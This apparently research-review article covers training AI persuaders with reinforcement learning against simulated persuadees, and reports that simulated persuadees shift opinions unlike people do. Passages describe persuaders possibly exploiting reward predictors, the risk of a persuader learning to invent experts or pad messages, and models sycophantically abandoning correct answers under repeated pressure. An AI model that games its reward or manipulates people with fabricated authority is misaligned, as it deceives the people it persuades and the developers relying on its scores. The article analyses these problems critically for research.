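| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | Undecided | Refusal |
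|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted only | 25.8 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 6.7 |
| Trained on the decision | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Trained on the decision and style | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Trained on turn rewards alone | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| PROBE-RPO | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |

PROBE-RPO won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best version trained on outcomes alone and 25.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models that received only a prompt. It did this by leaving far fewer persuadees undecided, although more of them refused than with the best outcome-only version.

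This is partly because fewer conversations were wasted in training. With turn rewards, only about 10 per cent of groups had identical final rewards, and in 83 per cent of those the turn rewards still differed between attempts.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. The outcome-only persuader was still improving when Liu and colleagues last tested it. It scored 21.7 per cent after 60 training steps and 35.8 per cent after 80, and they trained it further but report no later test. They also trained each version only once, and picked the best stage of each run using the same 120 scenarios they report results on. PROBE-RPO had already reached 52.5 per cent at 60 steps, so the turn rewards at least made learning much faster.

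Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit on a related task in *EIBench*, where they trained a model to comfort upset users, rebuild trust after its own mistakes and refuse demands without making people angrier. The simulated user keeps running scores for its negative emotion and its relationship with the model, and changes in these scores determine the reward for each turn. The final result is 0 if the user ends up no better or worse than at the start, and 100 if the user reaches a realistic good outcome. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged −22.4 before training, −4.9 after training on final results alone, and 22.4 after training on both final results and turn rewards.

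### Persuadees who warm to a proposal but don't commit

Turn rewards can help at a moderate weight but lose their entire benefit at a higher one. Liu and colleagues trained three persuaders that differed only in this weight. At their best stages, the persuaders won full acceptance in 35.8 per cent of scenarios with a weight of 0, 52.5 per cent with a weight of 0.5, and 30.0 per cent with a weight of 1.

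B hardly distinguishes full acceptance from conditional acceptance. Turn rewards added up to 0.48 on average in conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.46 in those that ended in conditional acceptance, while the final reward differs by two points between these outcomes. A persuadee who accepts conditionally has already changed its mind nearly completely, so moving to full acceptance adds almost nothing to the turn rewards.

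The turn rewards have more influence than their size suggests. They can never add more than 1, compared with a gap of two points in the final rewards, but the algorithm divides only the final rewards by their spread within each group, which roughly triples the relative influence of the turn rewards. At a weight of 1, the turn rewards supplied about a quarter of the training signal. The best persuader trained at that weight brought its persuadees to the same average belief as PROBE-RPO, 0.67, but secured full acceptance much less often. With further training, its full acceptances fell to 17.5 per cent while conditional ones rose to 43.3 per cent.

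The two rewards also favour different messages. Liu and colleagues labelled the moves in 5,108 messages and found that spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16.4-point higher chance of full acceptance. Yet that move had the lowest turn rewards of the thirteen they examined. Open questions about the persuadee's concerns had the highest turn rewards but no clear relation to acceptance. A persuader trained mostly on turn rewards will therefore keep asking sympathetic questions when it should be proposing a plan.

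For example, in a conversation with the scientist who resists pressure, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised B to 1 by its sixth turn. The scientist spent the remaining four turns promising to review the plan, and the conversation ended undecided.

Developers can't detect this problem by watching the training scores. The persuader with a weight of 1 had the highest acceptance rate of the three during training but the lowest on new scenarios. To guard against the problem, Zhu and colleagues subtracted each conversation's average turn reward from each turn's reward, so that the turn rewards shift credit between messages without raising the conversation's total reward. Without this step, their model scored 10.0 instead of 22.4. Even with it, results fell when they raised the weight too far, and Auzina and colleagues saw training collapse at high weights in Twenty Questions.

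### Questions first, plans later

The trained persuader asked an open question in about 80 per cent of its first messages. Questions then became much rarer, while concrete plans and requests for a commitment rose to a peak in the middle of the conversation. Liu and colleagues say the persuader learned this sequence purely through reinforcement learning, without explicit instruction.

The persuader didn't have to discover that it should ask about concerns before arguing. Every persuader's prompt includes that instruction, along with the advice "Diagnose first", and the judge that scores style also rewards it.

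Training seems to have added the second half. The untrained model had the same prompt and also asked fewer questions as conversations went on, but it offered far fewer concrete plans and more often just assured persuadees that the choice was theirs. Its persuadees came to answer "yes" when asked whether it understood their worries, but on average they still answered "no" when asked whether it was persuasive and whether they had become more open.

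### Other persuadees, and the missing human test

Some of what the persuader learned works on other models. On 60 of the test scenarios, it won full acceptance from Qwen3-14B in 52 per cent of cases, from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75 per cent and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45 per cent. With all three models, it did better than every prompted persuader in the comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, convinced a copy of itself in 38 per cent of cases.

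Personas who felt that the proposal threatened their identity fully accepted it in 65 per cent of cases when Qwen3-14B played them, but in 30 per cent when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that how hard a persuadee was to convince depended on the model as well as the persona.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation: B is a simulated person's report about itself, and they have not tested the persuader on humans. B is also cruder than its scale suggests, because in 83 per cent of readings the score for a question lay within 0.05 of either −1 or 1. None of the three questions asks whether the persuader's claims are true or whether the persuadee feels pushed. Liu and colleagues note that a question about felt pressure could count against the persuader, but they didn't use one in these experiments.

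Human judgements from the related projects give only indirect evidence. Yu and colleagues had both people and GPT-4o score their model. GPT-4o gave it 7.81, compared with 6.84 for a model trained with an earlier method. People gave it 5.89, compared with 5.41, a gain about half as large. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 4,000 human comparisons between 15 models, and the resulting ranking correlated closely with that of their main simulator (0.82). The model they had trained was not among the 15, so the comparisons don't show whether people would notice its improvement.

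### Choosing strategies by personality

An older kind of design has the persuader choose a strategy from a fixed menu at each turn. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, from KDDI Research, uses a menu of 27 strategies, including appeals to logic and to the charity's credibility. The program then looks for a suitable sentence among those that human persuaders wrote in Wang and colleagues' donation experiment. If none fits, another model writes the message.

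The choice depends on the conversation and on an estimate of the persuadee's personality. Participants in the donation experiment had completed questionnaires about their traits and values, and the developers converted the answers into 81 numbers per person. They trained a small network to predict these numbers from the latest exchange, so the persuader gets a new estimate at every turn.

The reward for each turn is 0.4 times the predicted agreement to donate, plus 0.4 times the predicted donation, minus 0.2 times a predicted change of mind. The algorithm learns to estimate how much reward will follow from each strategy, including reward in later turns, so a greeting can get credit for a donation several turns later.

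Unlike PROBE-RPO, the penalty for changes of mind accounts for people who agree and then don't follow through, as some did in the donation experiment. PROBE-RPO ends a conversation as soon as the persuadee fully accepts, so a persuader that extracts a hasty yes gets the same reward as one whose persuadee would still agree the next day.

However, the predictions behind the reward are very weak. They account for 15.5 per cent of the variation in donations, 6.3 per cent of the variation in changes of mind and 1.5 per cent of the variation in agreement, and the last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The simulated donor, played by a Mistral model, also offers little resistance. In the sample conversation, it is enthusiastic from its first reply and soon agrees to donate. When the persuader asks how much it would like to give, it apparently reverses their roles and asks whether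 two dollars would feel comfortable for the persuader.

Persuaders with personality estimates generally earned more total reward than those without. Adding the penalty reduced changes of mind and slightly increased donations. But the developers measured all these outcomes with the same predictors that supplied the training reward, so the persuader may only have learned which conversations the predictors score highly.

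## Are simulated persuadees easier to persuade than people?

The simulated donor in the KDDI experiment was keen to give almost from its first reply. It is tempting to conclude that language models are simply easier to persuade than people. But a persuadee can be credulous in several ways, and the experiments that compare models with people give different answers to four questions:

- How often does an opinion change at all?
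- How far does it move when it changes?
- Which way does it move? An opinion can drift towards the middle of the scale, or away from the persuader, as well as towards the claim.
- Does a worthless argument move it?

An average opinion shift combines how many people change their minds with how far each one moves. If an argument moves two people out of ten by two steps on a rating scale and the other eight don't move, the average change is 0.4 steps. If the same argument moves four simulated persuadees out of ten by one step each, the average is also 0.4, and a developer who looked only at averages would call the simulation accurate. But a persuader training on it would earn a reward twice as often, each time for a change half as large.

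### The synthetic persuasion paradox

In *From Synthetic to Human*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) ran the same experiment in encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour on 1,200 people and 2,400 simulated participants. They based half of the simulations on the real participants' data and gave the other half invented personas. Each participant talked to a chatbot that adapted to them, talked to a standard chatbot or read a fixed statement. Each format used one of four strategies: appealing to moral values, asking participants to think about their future selves, urging them to act, or using whatever approach the model chose. This makes twelve conditions, each with about 100 people, 100 simulations based on real participants and 100 invented personas if participants were split evenly.

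Simulated participants changed their stance significantly, whether they were invented personas or built from real participants' data, while real people's attitudes barely changed. Doudkin and colleagues call this the *synthetic persuasion paradox*. A chatbot can look effective throughout development and then have almost no effect on the people it is meant to reach. The simulations built from real data came closer to the human result than the invented personas, but they still overestimated the effect.

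This is evidence that simulated opinions move too much on average, but it does not show whether too many simulated participants changed their minds or whether each moved too far. A statistically significant change can also be fairly small, because the test compares the change with the variation between participants, and simulated participants usually vary less than people.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* reports experiments with 171 people in which conversations with language models changed opinions significantly more than control conversations did. But the environment may be an unusually hard subject to persuade people on, because most adults, unlike a model that has just been given a persona, have heard the arguments many times and have already decided what they are willing to do about them.

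Doudkin and colleagues released the experiment as a preprint, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, in March 2025, so the model that simulated the participants is older than most of the models in later comparisons.

### Are simulated effects always too large?

Larger studies of other messages found a similar exaggeration. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. According to a summary from QUT, an Australian university, they gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and the messages and questions from each experiment, then asked it to estimate the answers. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) reports that GPT-4's predictions for 469 effects correlated strongly with the measured effects, so it could often tell a stronger message from a weaker one, but its predictions were systematically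 too large.

Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, studied messages about climate change using an experiment in which 59,508 people from 62 countries had received one of eleven interventions or none. Three small models received each person's demographic and economic profile and predicted their belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act. The models reproduced existing opinions well, with an average country-level error for belief of less than one point on a 100-point scale.

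They did much worse at estimating the effect of an intervention, meaning the difference it makes compared with no intervention. Averaged over belief, policy support and action, their estimates were off by about nine points. Linear regression, a simple statistical method, was off by 4.3 points, though it had the advantage of learning from examples of the human data. A developer who checks only whether a simulated audience holds realistic opinions could therefore miss that its reactions are unrealistic.

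The exaggeration also depended on how an intervention was supposed to work. The table shows how much GPT-4o-mini, one of the three models, overestimated the effects, in points.

| Type of intervention | Effect on belief | Effect on policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining a situation, such as one's own future | 10.05 | 6.24 |
| Reasoning from information, such as the scientific consensus | 8.09 | 5.52 |
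| Norms of a group or culture | 3.34 | 3.83 |

Imagining one's future self was also a strategy in the experiment by Doudkin and colleagues. The exercise depends on an inner experience that a person may or may not have, but the model seems to respond as if the exercise had worked.

Attitudes and actions were also too strongly correlated in simulated participants. Among people, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's predictions it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji had the model reason step by step about the person's values, beliefs and norms. So a simulated donor who comes to like a charity is probably more likely to give than a person with the same opinion.

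Outside persuasion, simulated participants can respond more strongly or less strongly than people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind PROBE-RPO, repeated twelve published psychology and economics experiments with ten models in place of the participants. Their paper, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, tests 45 findings that later human research had supported. When the original participants had shown an effect in one direction, the simulated participants showed no effect or the opposite one in 50 per cent of comparisons. When the direction was right, 54 per cent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the human size, excluding cases where the human effect was close to zero. More effects were too large than too small. Together, these figures suggest that only about a quarter of simulated effects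 had both the right direction and roughly the right size.

One of the experiments asked whether a company chairman had intentionally caused a side effect of his decision. When the side effect was harmful, 82 per cent of people said yes, compared with 23 per cent when it was helpful. In the typical simulated sample, the figures were 95.7 and 0 per cent, which exaggerates a real tendency. Another experiment asked students how comfortable they and their fellow students were with drinking on campus. People rated their peers 1.71 points more comfortable than themselves, but the typical simulated gap was 0.63 points. In a well-known choice between a sure option and a gamble, people switch preference depending on whether the question describes lives saved or lives lost, while most simulations chose the sure option with either wording.

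Chance does not explain failures on this scale. When Liu, Shang and colleagues simulated repeating the original studies with new samples of people, the results agreed with the original conclusions on about 85 per cent of tests. The best of the forty combinations of model and participant description agreed on 59 per cent.

The results also show that a developer can't correct simulated effects by dividing them all by the same number. Even GPT-5 Nano, which matched human effect sizes best, produced effects in about the right overall range but often attached large ones to the wrong findings. Its effects had a correlation of about 0.30 with the human ones, much weaker than the strong correlation for GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments. The difference may lie in the task, because answering a laboratory problem in character is harder to get right than estimating how people will respond to a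 message. The results of *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) fall between these two. In a task about judging the accuracy of political headlines, models reproduced the existence and direction of an effect, but not reliably its size.

### More frequent but smaller changes

An experiment with 391 people in Britain comes closest to separating how often opinions change from how much they change, because it followed each person individually. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants answered on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read three comments on each topic from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and then answered again,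 which produced 1,173 pairs of answers.

Six models then simulated each participant. The prompt contained the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and, most importantly, their real starting opinion. Given the same comments, each model predicted the person's new opinion. The table shows the results in steps on the five-step scale. The average difference is the human answer minus the simulated one, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The typical error counts only the size of the difference.

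| Model | Average difference | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama showed a systematic bias in one direction. GPT-5.2's bias would also have counted as systematic if it had been the only model tested, but Pohl and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they were testing six. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest typical error, because its errors about individuals mostly cancelled out in the average.

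Simulated opinions changed more often than human ones with all six models. People usually kept their initial opinion, but when they changed it, they tended to move further than the simulated opinions did. These differences nearly offset each other, so the average change, ignoring direction, was only slightly larger in the simulations than among people.

These simulated persuadees therefore changed their opinions too often but, if anything, moved too little when they did. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model trained to follow instructions may treat a request for its updated opinion as an instruction to change it, although they did not test this. They also cite earlier research on advice, in which simulated participants rarely kept their first judgement and moved towards the advice much more readily than people did.

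Frequent small shifts in opinion make training easier but misrepresent how people respond. In ToMAP, Alice, the persuader, earns a reward if either of Bob's ratings moves by even one step. If Bob shifts by a step after most reasonable-sounding arguments, she gets plenty of feedback, but much of it rewards arguments that would not have changed a person's opinion. She also gets little practice at producing the rare, large changes that people may make when they do reconsider.

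### Drifting towards the middle

The finding that five models had no directional bias does not show that simulated persuadees resist a one-sided persuader, the kind always involved in training, as well as people do. Participants in the British experiment read mixed sets of comments, some leaning towards the claim, some leaning against it, and some more neutral. A model that moved too far in the direction of each set would end up too favourable after the first kind and too unfavourable after the second, but its average error could still be zero. When Pohl and colleagues split the results by topic and by set of comments, they found differences that had cancelled out in the overall figures.

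Nearly all the models also chose the neutral answer too often and the extreme answers too rarely. Bob starts out opposed to the claim, so any drift towards neutrality counts as a shift in Alice's favour, whether or not her argument caused it. In the ToMAP experiments, the persuadee ended up close to neutral on average. Drift cannot explain why trained persuaders did better than untrained ones against the same persuadee, but it may explain part of the shift that even untrained ones achieved. Control conversations about an unrelated topic would show how much, as they do in experiments on people.

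The wording of the question can also shift an opinion. Half the participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and half saw its opposite. People's support for a basic income fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.43 and 0.36 steps). When Gemini 3 Flash simulated them, support fell by 0.54 steps under the favourable wording but by only about 0.05 under the unfavourable one. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap (0.50 and 0.13). Asking Bob about both a claim and its opposite, as Han and colleagues do, should help balance out these errors.

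### Does a worthless argument work?

None of these experiments gave people and models deliberately bad arguments. Pohl and colleagues chose comments good enough to plausibly change someone's mind, and Doudkin and colleagues used established strategies. A persuadee that moved too much in either experiment may have overreacted to a decent argument, which is a different fault from failing to recognise a bad one.

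Li and Ji provide indirect evidence by rewriting three of the climate interventions to remove their persuasive force while keeping the structure of the text. For the message about scientific consensus, the rewrite reduced GPT-4o-mini's error in predicting the effect on belief by 4.49 points, so the model was responding at least partly to the content. For the exercise about one's future self, the rewrite reduced the error by only 1.15 points, although the model overestimated the effects of interventions of that type by about ten points on average. A text without persuasive force should change few minds, so most of this overestimate probably came from something other than the argument, perhaps because the model predicts an effect for any exercise people complete.

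The main evidence for this kind of credulity therefore comes from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, where trivial arguments moved plain language-model persuadees. The British experiment adds one reason for suspicion, because the models' judgments of how convincing a comment was were almost unrelated to those of the people they were simulating.

### How much depends on the model and the prompt?

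Some models are much easier to persuade than others, as Mistral and Llama were in Cheng and You's experiments. A comparison between people and a single model is therefore weak evidence about other models.

In further tests by Pohl and colleagues on the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, larger models generally had a smaller typical error, down to 0.78 steps for the best Qwen model and 0.69 for the best Gemma model. But model size was not consistently related to systematic bias in one direction. Newer models were not always more accurate either. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, was at least as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly more accurate than GPT-5.2.

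A common explanation for credulity is that developers train chatbots to please their users. If that were the main cause, a model should become a worse stand-in for people as this training proceeds. Pohl and colleagues compared released versions of OLMo 3 from several stages of training and found no general trend in either direction. This does not rule out sycophancy, because they measured how accurately the models read comments, whereas a simulated persuadee used in training has to answer someone who keeps pressing it.

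Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Li and Ji had GPT-4o-mini reason about each person's values, beliefs and norms before answering, its error in predicting effects on belief fell from 12.5 points to 3.9, but its error for action did not improve. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, every model became more resistant to persuasion when the prompt asked it to observe a person from outside instead of speaking as that person. Most training setups have the persuadee speak in the first person, which may make the same model easier to persuade.

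### Personas add less than they seem to

Developers often describe a persuadee in detail, hoping the model will react like that person. In the British experiment, demographic details and personality scores made little difference to accuracy. When Pohl and colleagues removed either or both from the prompts of three models, but kept the starting opinion and familiarity with the topic, accuracy did not consistently rise or fall. For GPT-5 Mini, the average difference from the human answers was about 0.01 steps with the complete persona and just as small without either part.

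Apart from one category of employment, no demographic or personality trait noticeably affected how real people changed their opinions. But when simulating people, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B changed their opinions differently depending on how agreeable the persona was, and GPT-5.2 responded to the persona's ethnicity and education. A persuader trained on personas like these could learn to adjust its approach to traits that affect only the simulation.

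Liu, Shang and colleagues found a slightly larger benefit from demographic details in their twelve experiments. Adding these details to an instruction to act as a human participant improved agreement with the human results by about three percentage points on average, and improved it for eight of the ten models. Also adding a detailed life story did not improve agreement further on average, because it helped with some findings and hurt with others.

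A simulation can also match a population's overall preferences without accurately predicting those of its members. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated twins reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own repeated judgements did. Compared with the real participants, the twins also talked about different topics, resembled one another far more, and were more easily influenced by the position in which a chatbot appeared. Because the experiment measured which chatbot people preferred, it does not show that the twins were easier to persuade. But a persuader learns from individual reactions, and the results show that even a profile drawn from a real person's earlier survey answers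 may not reproduce that person's reactions.

### When the model has to invent the starting opinion

The starting opinion mattered far more than anything else in the persona. Pohl and colleagues repeated their experiment without telling the models what participants had originally thought. Each model first had to guess a participant's opinion from their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, then read the comments and update the guess. All six models produced unrealistic starting opinions, with too few at the extremes. After updating, all six also showed a systematic bias in their final answers, including the five that had shown none when given the real opinions.

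An error in predicting someone's initial opinion easily compounds with an error in predicting how that opinion changes. Suppose a woman strongly disagrees with a claim, reads the comments and does not change her mind. A model that has to predict her initial opinion might have her mildly disagree, then move to neutral after reading the same comments. Her simulated final opinion is then two steps from her real one, and the program records that she was persuaded when she was not.

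This may help explain why the British results differ from the exaggerated effects in other studies. Li and Ji gave their models a demographic and economic profile but no earlier opinion, and the respondents in the GPT-4 forecasts were hypothetical. Doudkin and colleagues got closer to the human result when they built the simulations from real participants' data than when they invented the personas. These findings are consistent with the starting opinion being responsible, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

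Training a persuader makes the problem harder to avoid. The developer usually assigns the persuadee's first opinion, so it belongs to no real person. Even if it did, only the first reply would start from a real opinion, because each later reply starts from the one the model produced in the previous turn. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting risk *simulation drift*, in which each step moves the simulated opinions a little further from human ones and the next step begins from there. They tested only a single step, but PROBE-RPO's conversations run for up to ten turns.

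## Are simulated persuadees moved by the same arguments as people?

A simulated persuadee that changes its opinion too easily can still be useful for training, as long as the arguments that move it most are also the ones that move people most. This is because algorithms like the one behind PROBE-RPO score each attempt relative to the others in its group.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A persuader tries three arguments for banning cars from a city centre, and each number shows how many steps opinion shifted on a five-step scale.

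| Argument (illustration only) | People | Persuadee that overreacts | Persuadee that misranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper's account of life after a ban | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Pollution figures from a nearby city | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The persuadee's own points, restated with an expert's name attached | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The persuadee that overreacts shifts twice as far as people do, but the algorithm subtracts the average shift and divides by the standard deviation, so the three arguments still score 1.22, 0 and −1.22, as they would with people. The persuadee that misranks has the same average shift as people, so it would pass a check on averages, but it reverses the scores to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Training against it makes the persuader use the shopkeeper's story less and the expert's name more.

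Overreaction is a problem when it pushes answers to the end of the scale, because the algorithm can't rank three arguments if the persuadee answers "Agree" to all of them. Random misranking does little harm. The errors mostly cancel over thousands of comparisons, so the persuader just learns more slowly, but errors don't cancel if the persuadee consistently prefers the wrong kind of argument.

The choice of persuadee can change which persuader looks best. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, a persuader that offered only trivial arguments ranked first or second out of six against plain language-model persuadees, but last against a persuadee built around an explicit network of beliefs. Researchers need to know how people reacted to the same messages to tell which ranking is closer to the human one.

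### Can models tell which message works?

Models do well at one version of this task, forecasting the results of survey experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the measured effects in American survey experiments and GPT-4's forecasts, later published by Ashokkumar and colleagues. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, and the forecasts were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups.

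Those forecasts cover many different experiments and average over a national sample. A persuader in training tries several times to convince one persuadee of the same claim, so the persuadee has to respond correctly to much smaller differences between those attempts.

A simulated audience may also have to distinguish between changing what someone thinks and changing what they do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared the effects of climate interventions on belief and action. Among people, an intervention's effect on belief was almost unrelated to its effect on action (a correlation of −0.03). In GPT-4o-mini's predictions, the correlation was 0.82 when the model reasoned step by step. The predicted effects on action also didn't match the strength of the argument. Removing the persuasive force from a message about scientific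 consensus raised the predicted effect on action by 3.46 points, while reversing the argument lowered it by only 1.27.

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuasionBench, which includes a test where models pick the more popular of two similarly worded tweets. The same company account had posted both tweets within 45 days of each other, but one got far more likes. GPT-4o was right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 60 to 62 per cent with ten examples in its prompt. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on real tweets and their likes reached nearly 79 per cent, so the text did contain clues that GPT-4o did not use. However, likes don't show whether a tweet persuaded anyone, since people can like a tweet without changing their minds.

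Newer results on actual changes of mind are only slightly better. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski et al., 2026) used 807 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Both replies in a pair addressed the same subject, but only one had persuaded the original poster. Five models, including OpenAI's o3, scored each reply from 1 to 10. They gave the winning reply the higher score in 54 to 57 per cent of pairs when they saw only the replies, and in 59 to 62 per cent when they also saw the original post. The best result, 64.5 per cent, came from a small classifier trained on o3's ratings of six persuasion strategies. When the models saw both replies at once, they tended to choose the second regardless of its content.

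If a simulated persuadee ranks two arguments correctly 60 per cent of the time, its rewards favour the less persuasive argument in the other 40 per cent of comparisons. A persuader could still learn something useful from these rewards, provided the errors are mostly random.

### Replies that changed a real person's mind

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* has models play the persuadee, which is closer to what happens in training. ChangeMyView users award a delta symbol to a reply that changes their view. Using 2,262 posts, the researchers paired each reply that had directly earned a delta with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, for a total of 3,016 pairs. Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models, then played the post's author. Each model read one reply at a time and decided, as the author, whether it had changed their view.

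The models' agreement with the real authors, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even GPT-5.5 was right only 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Some models were persuaded too often and others too rarely, but neither kind was good at distinguishing replies that had persuaded the real author from replies that had not. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84 per cent of the successful replies and 75 per cent of the failed ones, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38 per cent and 27 per cent. Replacing Gemini with the less credulous GLM would reward the persuader less often for weak arguments, but the gap between successful and failed replies, which the persuader learns from, would grow only from 9 percentage points to 11.

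Part of the disagreement comes from the human data. A missing delta shows only that the author did not credit that reply, and the author may have changed their mind later in the exchange. The study also didn't ask other people to play the authors, so it can't show whether a human stand-in would have done better than GPT-5.5. Predicting what will persuade someone else is hard for people too. Singh and colleagues found only weak correlations (0.04 to 0.21) between how much professional marketers spent on more than 1,000 ads and how well the ads performed.

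The models tend to make the same mistakes, which is the stronger evidence against them. Even the two least similar models agreed with each other slightly more (0.190) than GPT-5.5 agreed with people. If the errors were random, we would not expect the models to share them. The overlap also weakens tests on held-out persuadees.

### Cues that persuade people and cues that persuade models

To find the source of the disagreement, the researchers measured how nine features of the posts and replies related to whether the author, or the model playing the author, changed their mind. The table shows odds ratios for eight of them. A ratio above 1 means persuasion was more likely when the feature was stronger, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely. An asterisk marks ratios that are not statistically distinguishable from 1.

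| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses words that are not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Reply uses bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Original post is longer | 0.95 | 0.83 |
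| Original post uses "I" and "my" more often | 0.99* | 1.16 |

Length was the strongest cue for both people and models, and links also had similar effects on both. The clearest difference was in novelty, which made a reply more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models. Assertive wording helped with people and made no clear difference with models. A persuader trained against simulated persuadees like these would learn to rework the persuadee's own points, even when a person would have responded better to something new.

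The researchers list formatting among the cues that sway models more than people, but this is doubtful because the two odds ratios are almost identical. The odds ratio for people narrowly misses statistical significance, while the one for models is more precise because it draws on the judgements of eight models.

GPT-5.1 also labelled each reply as an appeal to reason, emotion or credibility, or a combination. Appeals to credibility could rest on personal experience, expertise or an authoritative source. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 per cent of people but only 24 per cent of models, though there were only about 60 such replies, 1 per cent of the data. Models seemed to give credibility too much weight. They accepted 66 per cent of the replies that combined all three appeals, while people accepted 57 per cent. That comparison uses about 900 replies but does not isolate the effect of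 credibility, and the few replies that relied on credibility alone persuaded people and models about equally often (31 and 30 per cent). If this tendency is real, training on it would be dangerous, because a persuader can easily invent an expert.

All of these figures are associations in forum posts. Long replies may succeed with people because their writers put more effort into them. If so, a persuader that only pads its messages would persuade the simulated persuadee more often, but not a person.

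### Playing the persuadee or watching it

All eight models accepted fewer of both the successful and the failed replies when they observed the exchange than when they played the author. People tend to make the opposite error, believing that others are easier to persuade than themselves.

When prompted as an observer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its answer in 59 per cent of cases, the most of any model. It accepted 24 per cent of the successful replies, down from 84, and 17 per cent of the failed ones, down from 75. The gap between the two rates narrowed, so the new prompt made the model accept fewer replies without making it better at telling successful ones from failed ones. Across the eight models, the observer role brought the weights of most textual cues closer to the human weights, except for reply length and the use of "I" in the original post. The ranking of appeals by effectiveness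 stayed largely the same, and purely emotional replies were still the least effective.

### Does training models to be agreeable make them give way?

The researchers attribute the difference between the two roles to sycophancy. A model playing the author receives the argument as if a user had written it, and developers train chatbots on human ratings that tend to favour agreement. This tendency would not affect a model playing an observer. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. The two prompts also set different tasks, and a model playing an observer may predict that most people don't change their minds.

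In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that models yield to pressure. They asked nine models multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and safety. When a model answered correctly, they spent three turns trying to talk it into a wrong answer, either by only repeating that answer or by adding one of six kinds of appeal. The seven openly available models gave up the correct answer 76 per cent of the time after repetition alone and 74 per cent after apparent evidence, so the evidence was no more effective than repetition. It did make a difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which gave up the correct answer 32 per cent of the time after repetition and 41 per cent after evidence.

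The seven models include Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, which Han and colleagues and Cheng and You used as training persuadees. Llama abandoned 97 per cent of its correct answers on general knowledge, more than any other model. Yet it was the hardest to persuade on opinions of the three persuadees in Cheng and You's experiments, so a model that is easily persuaded on facts may not be on other subjects.

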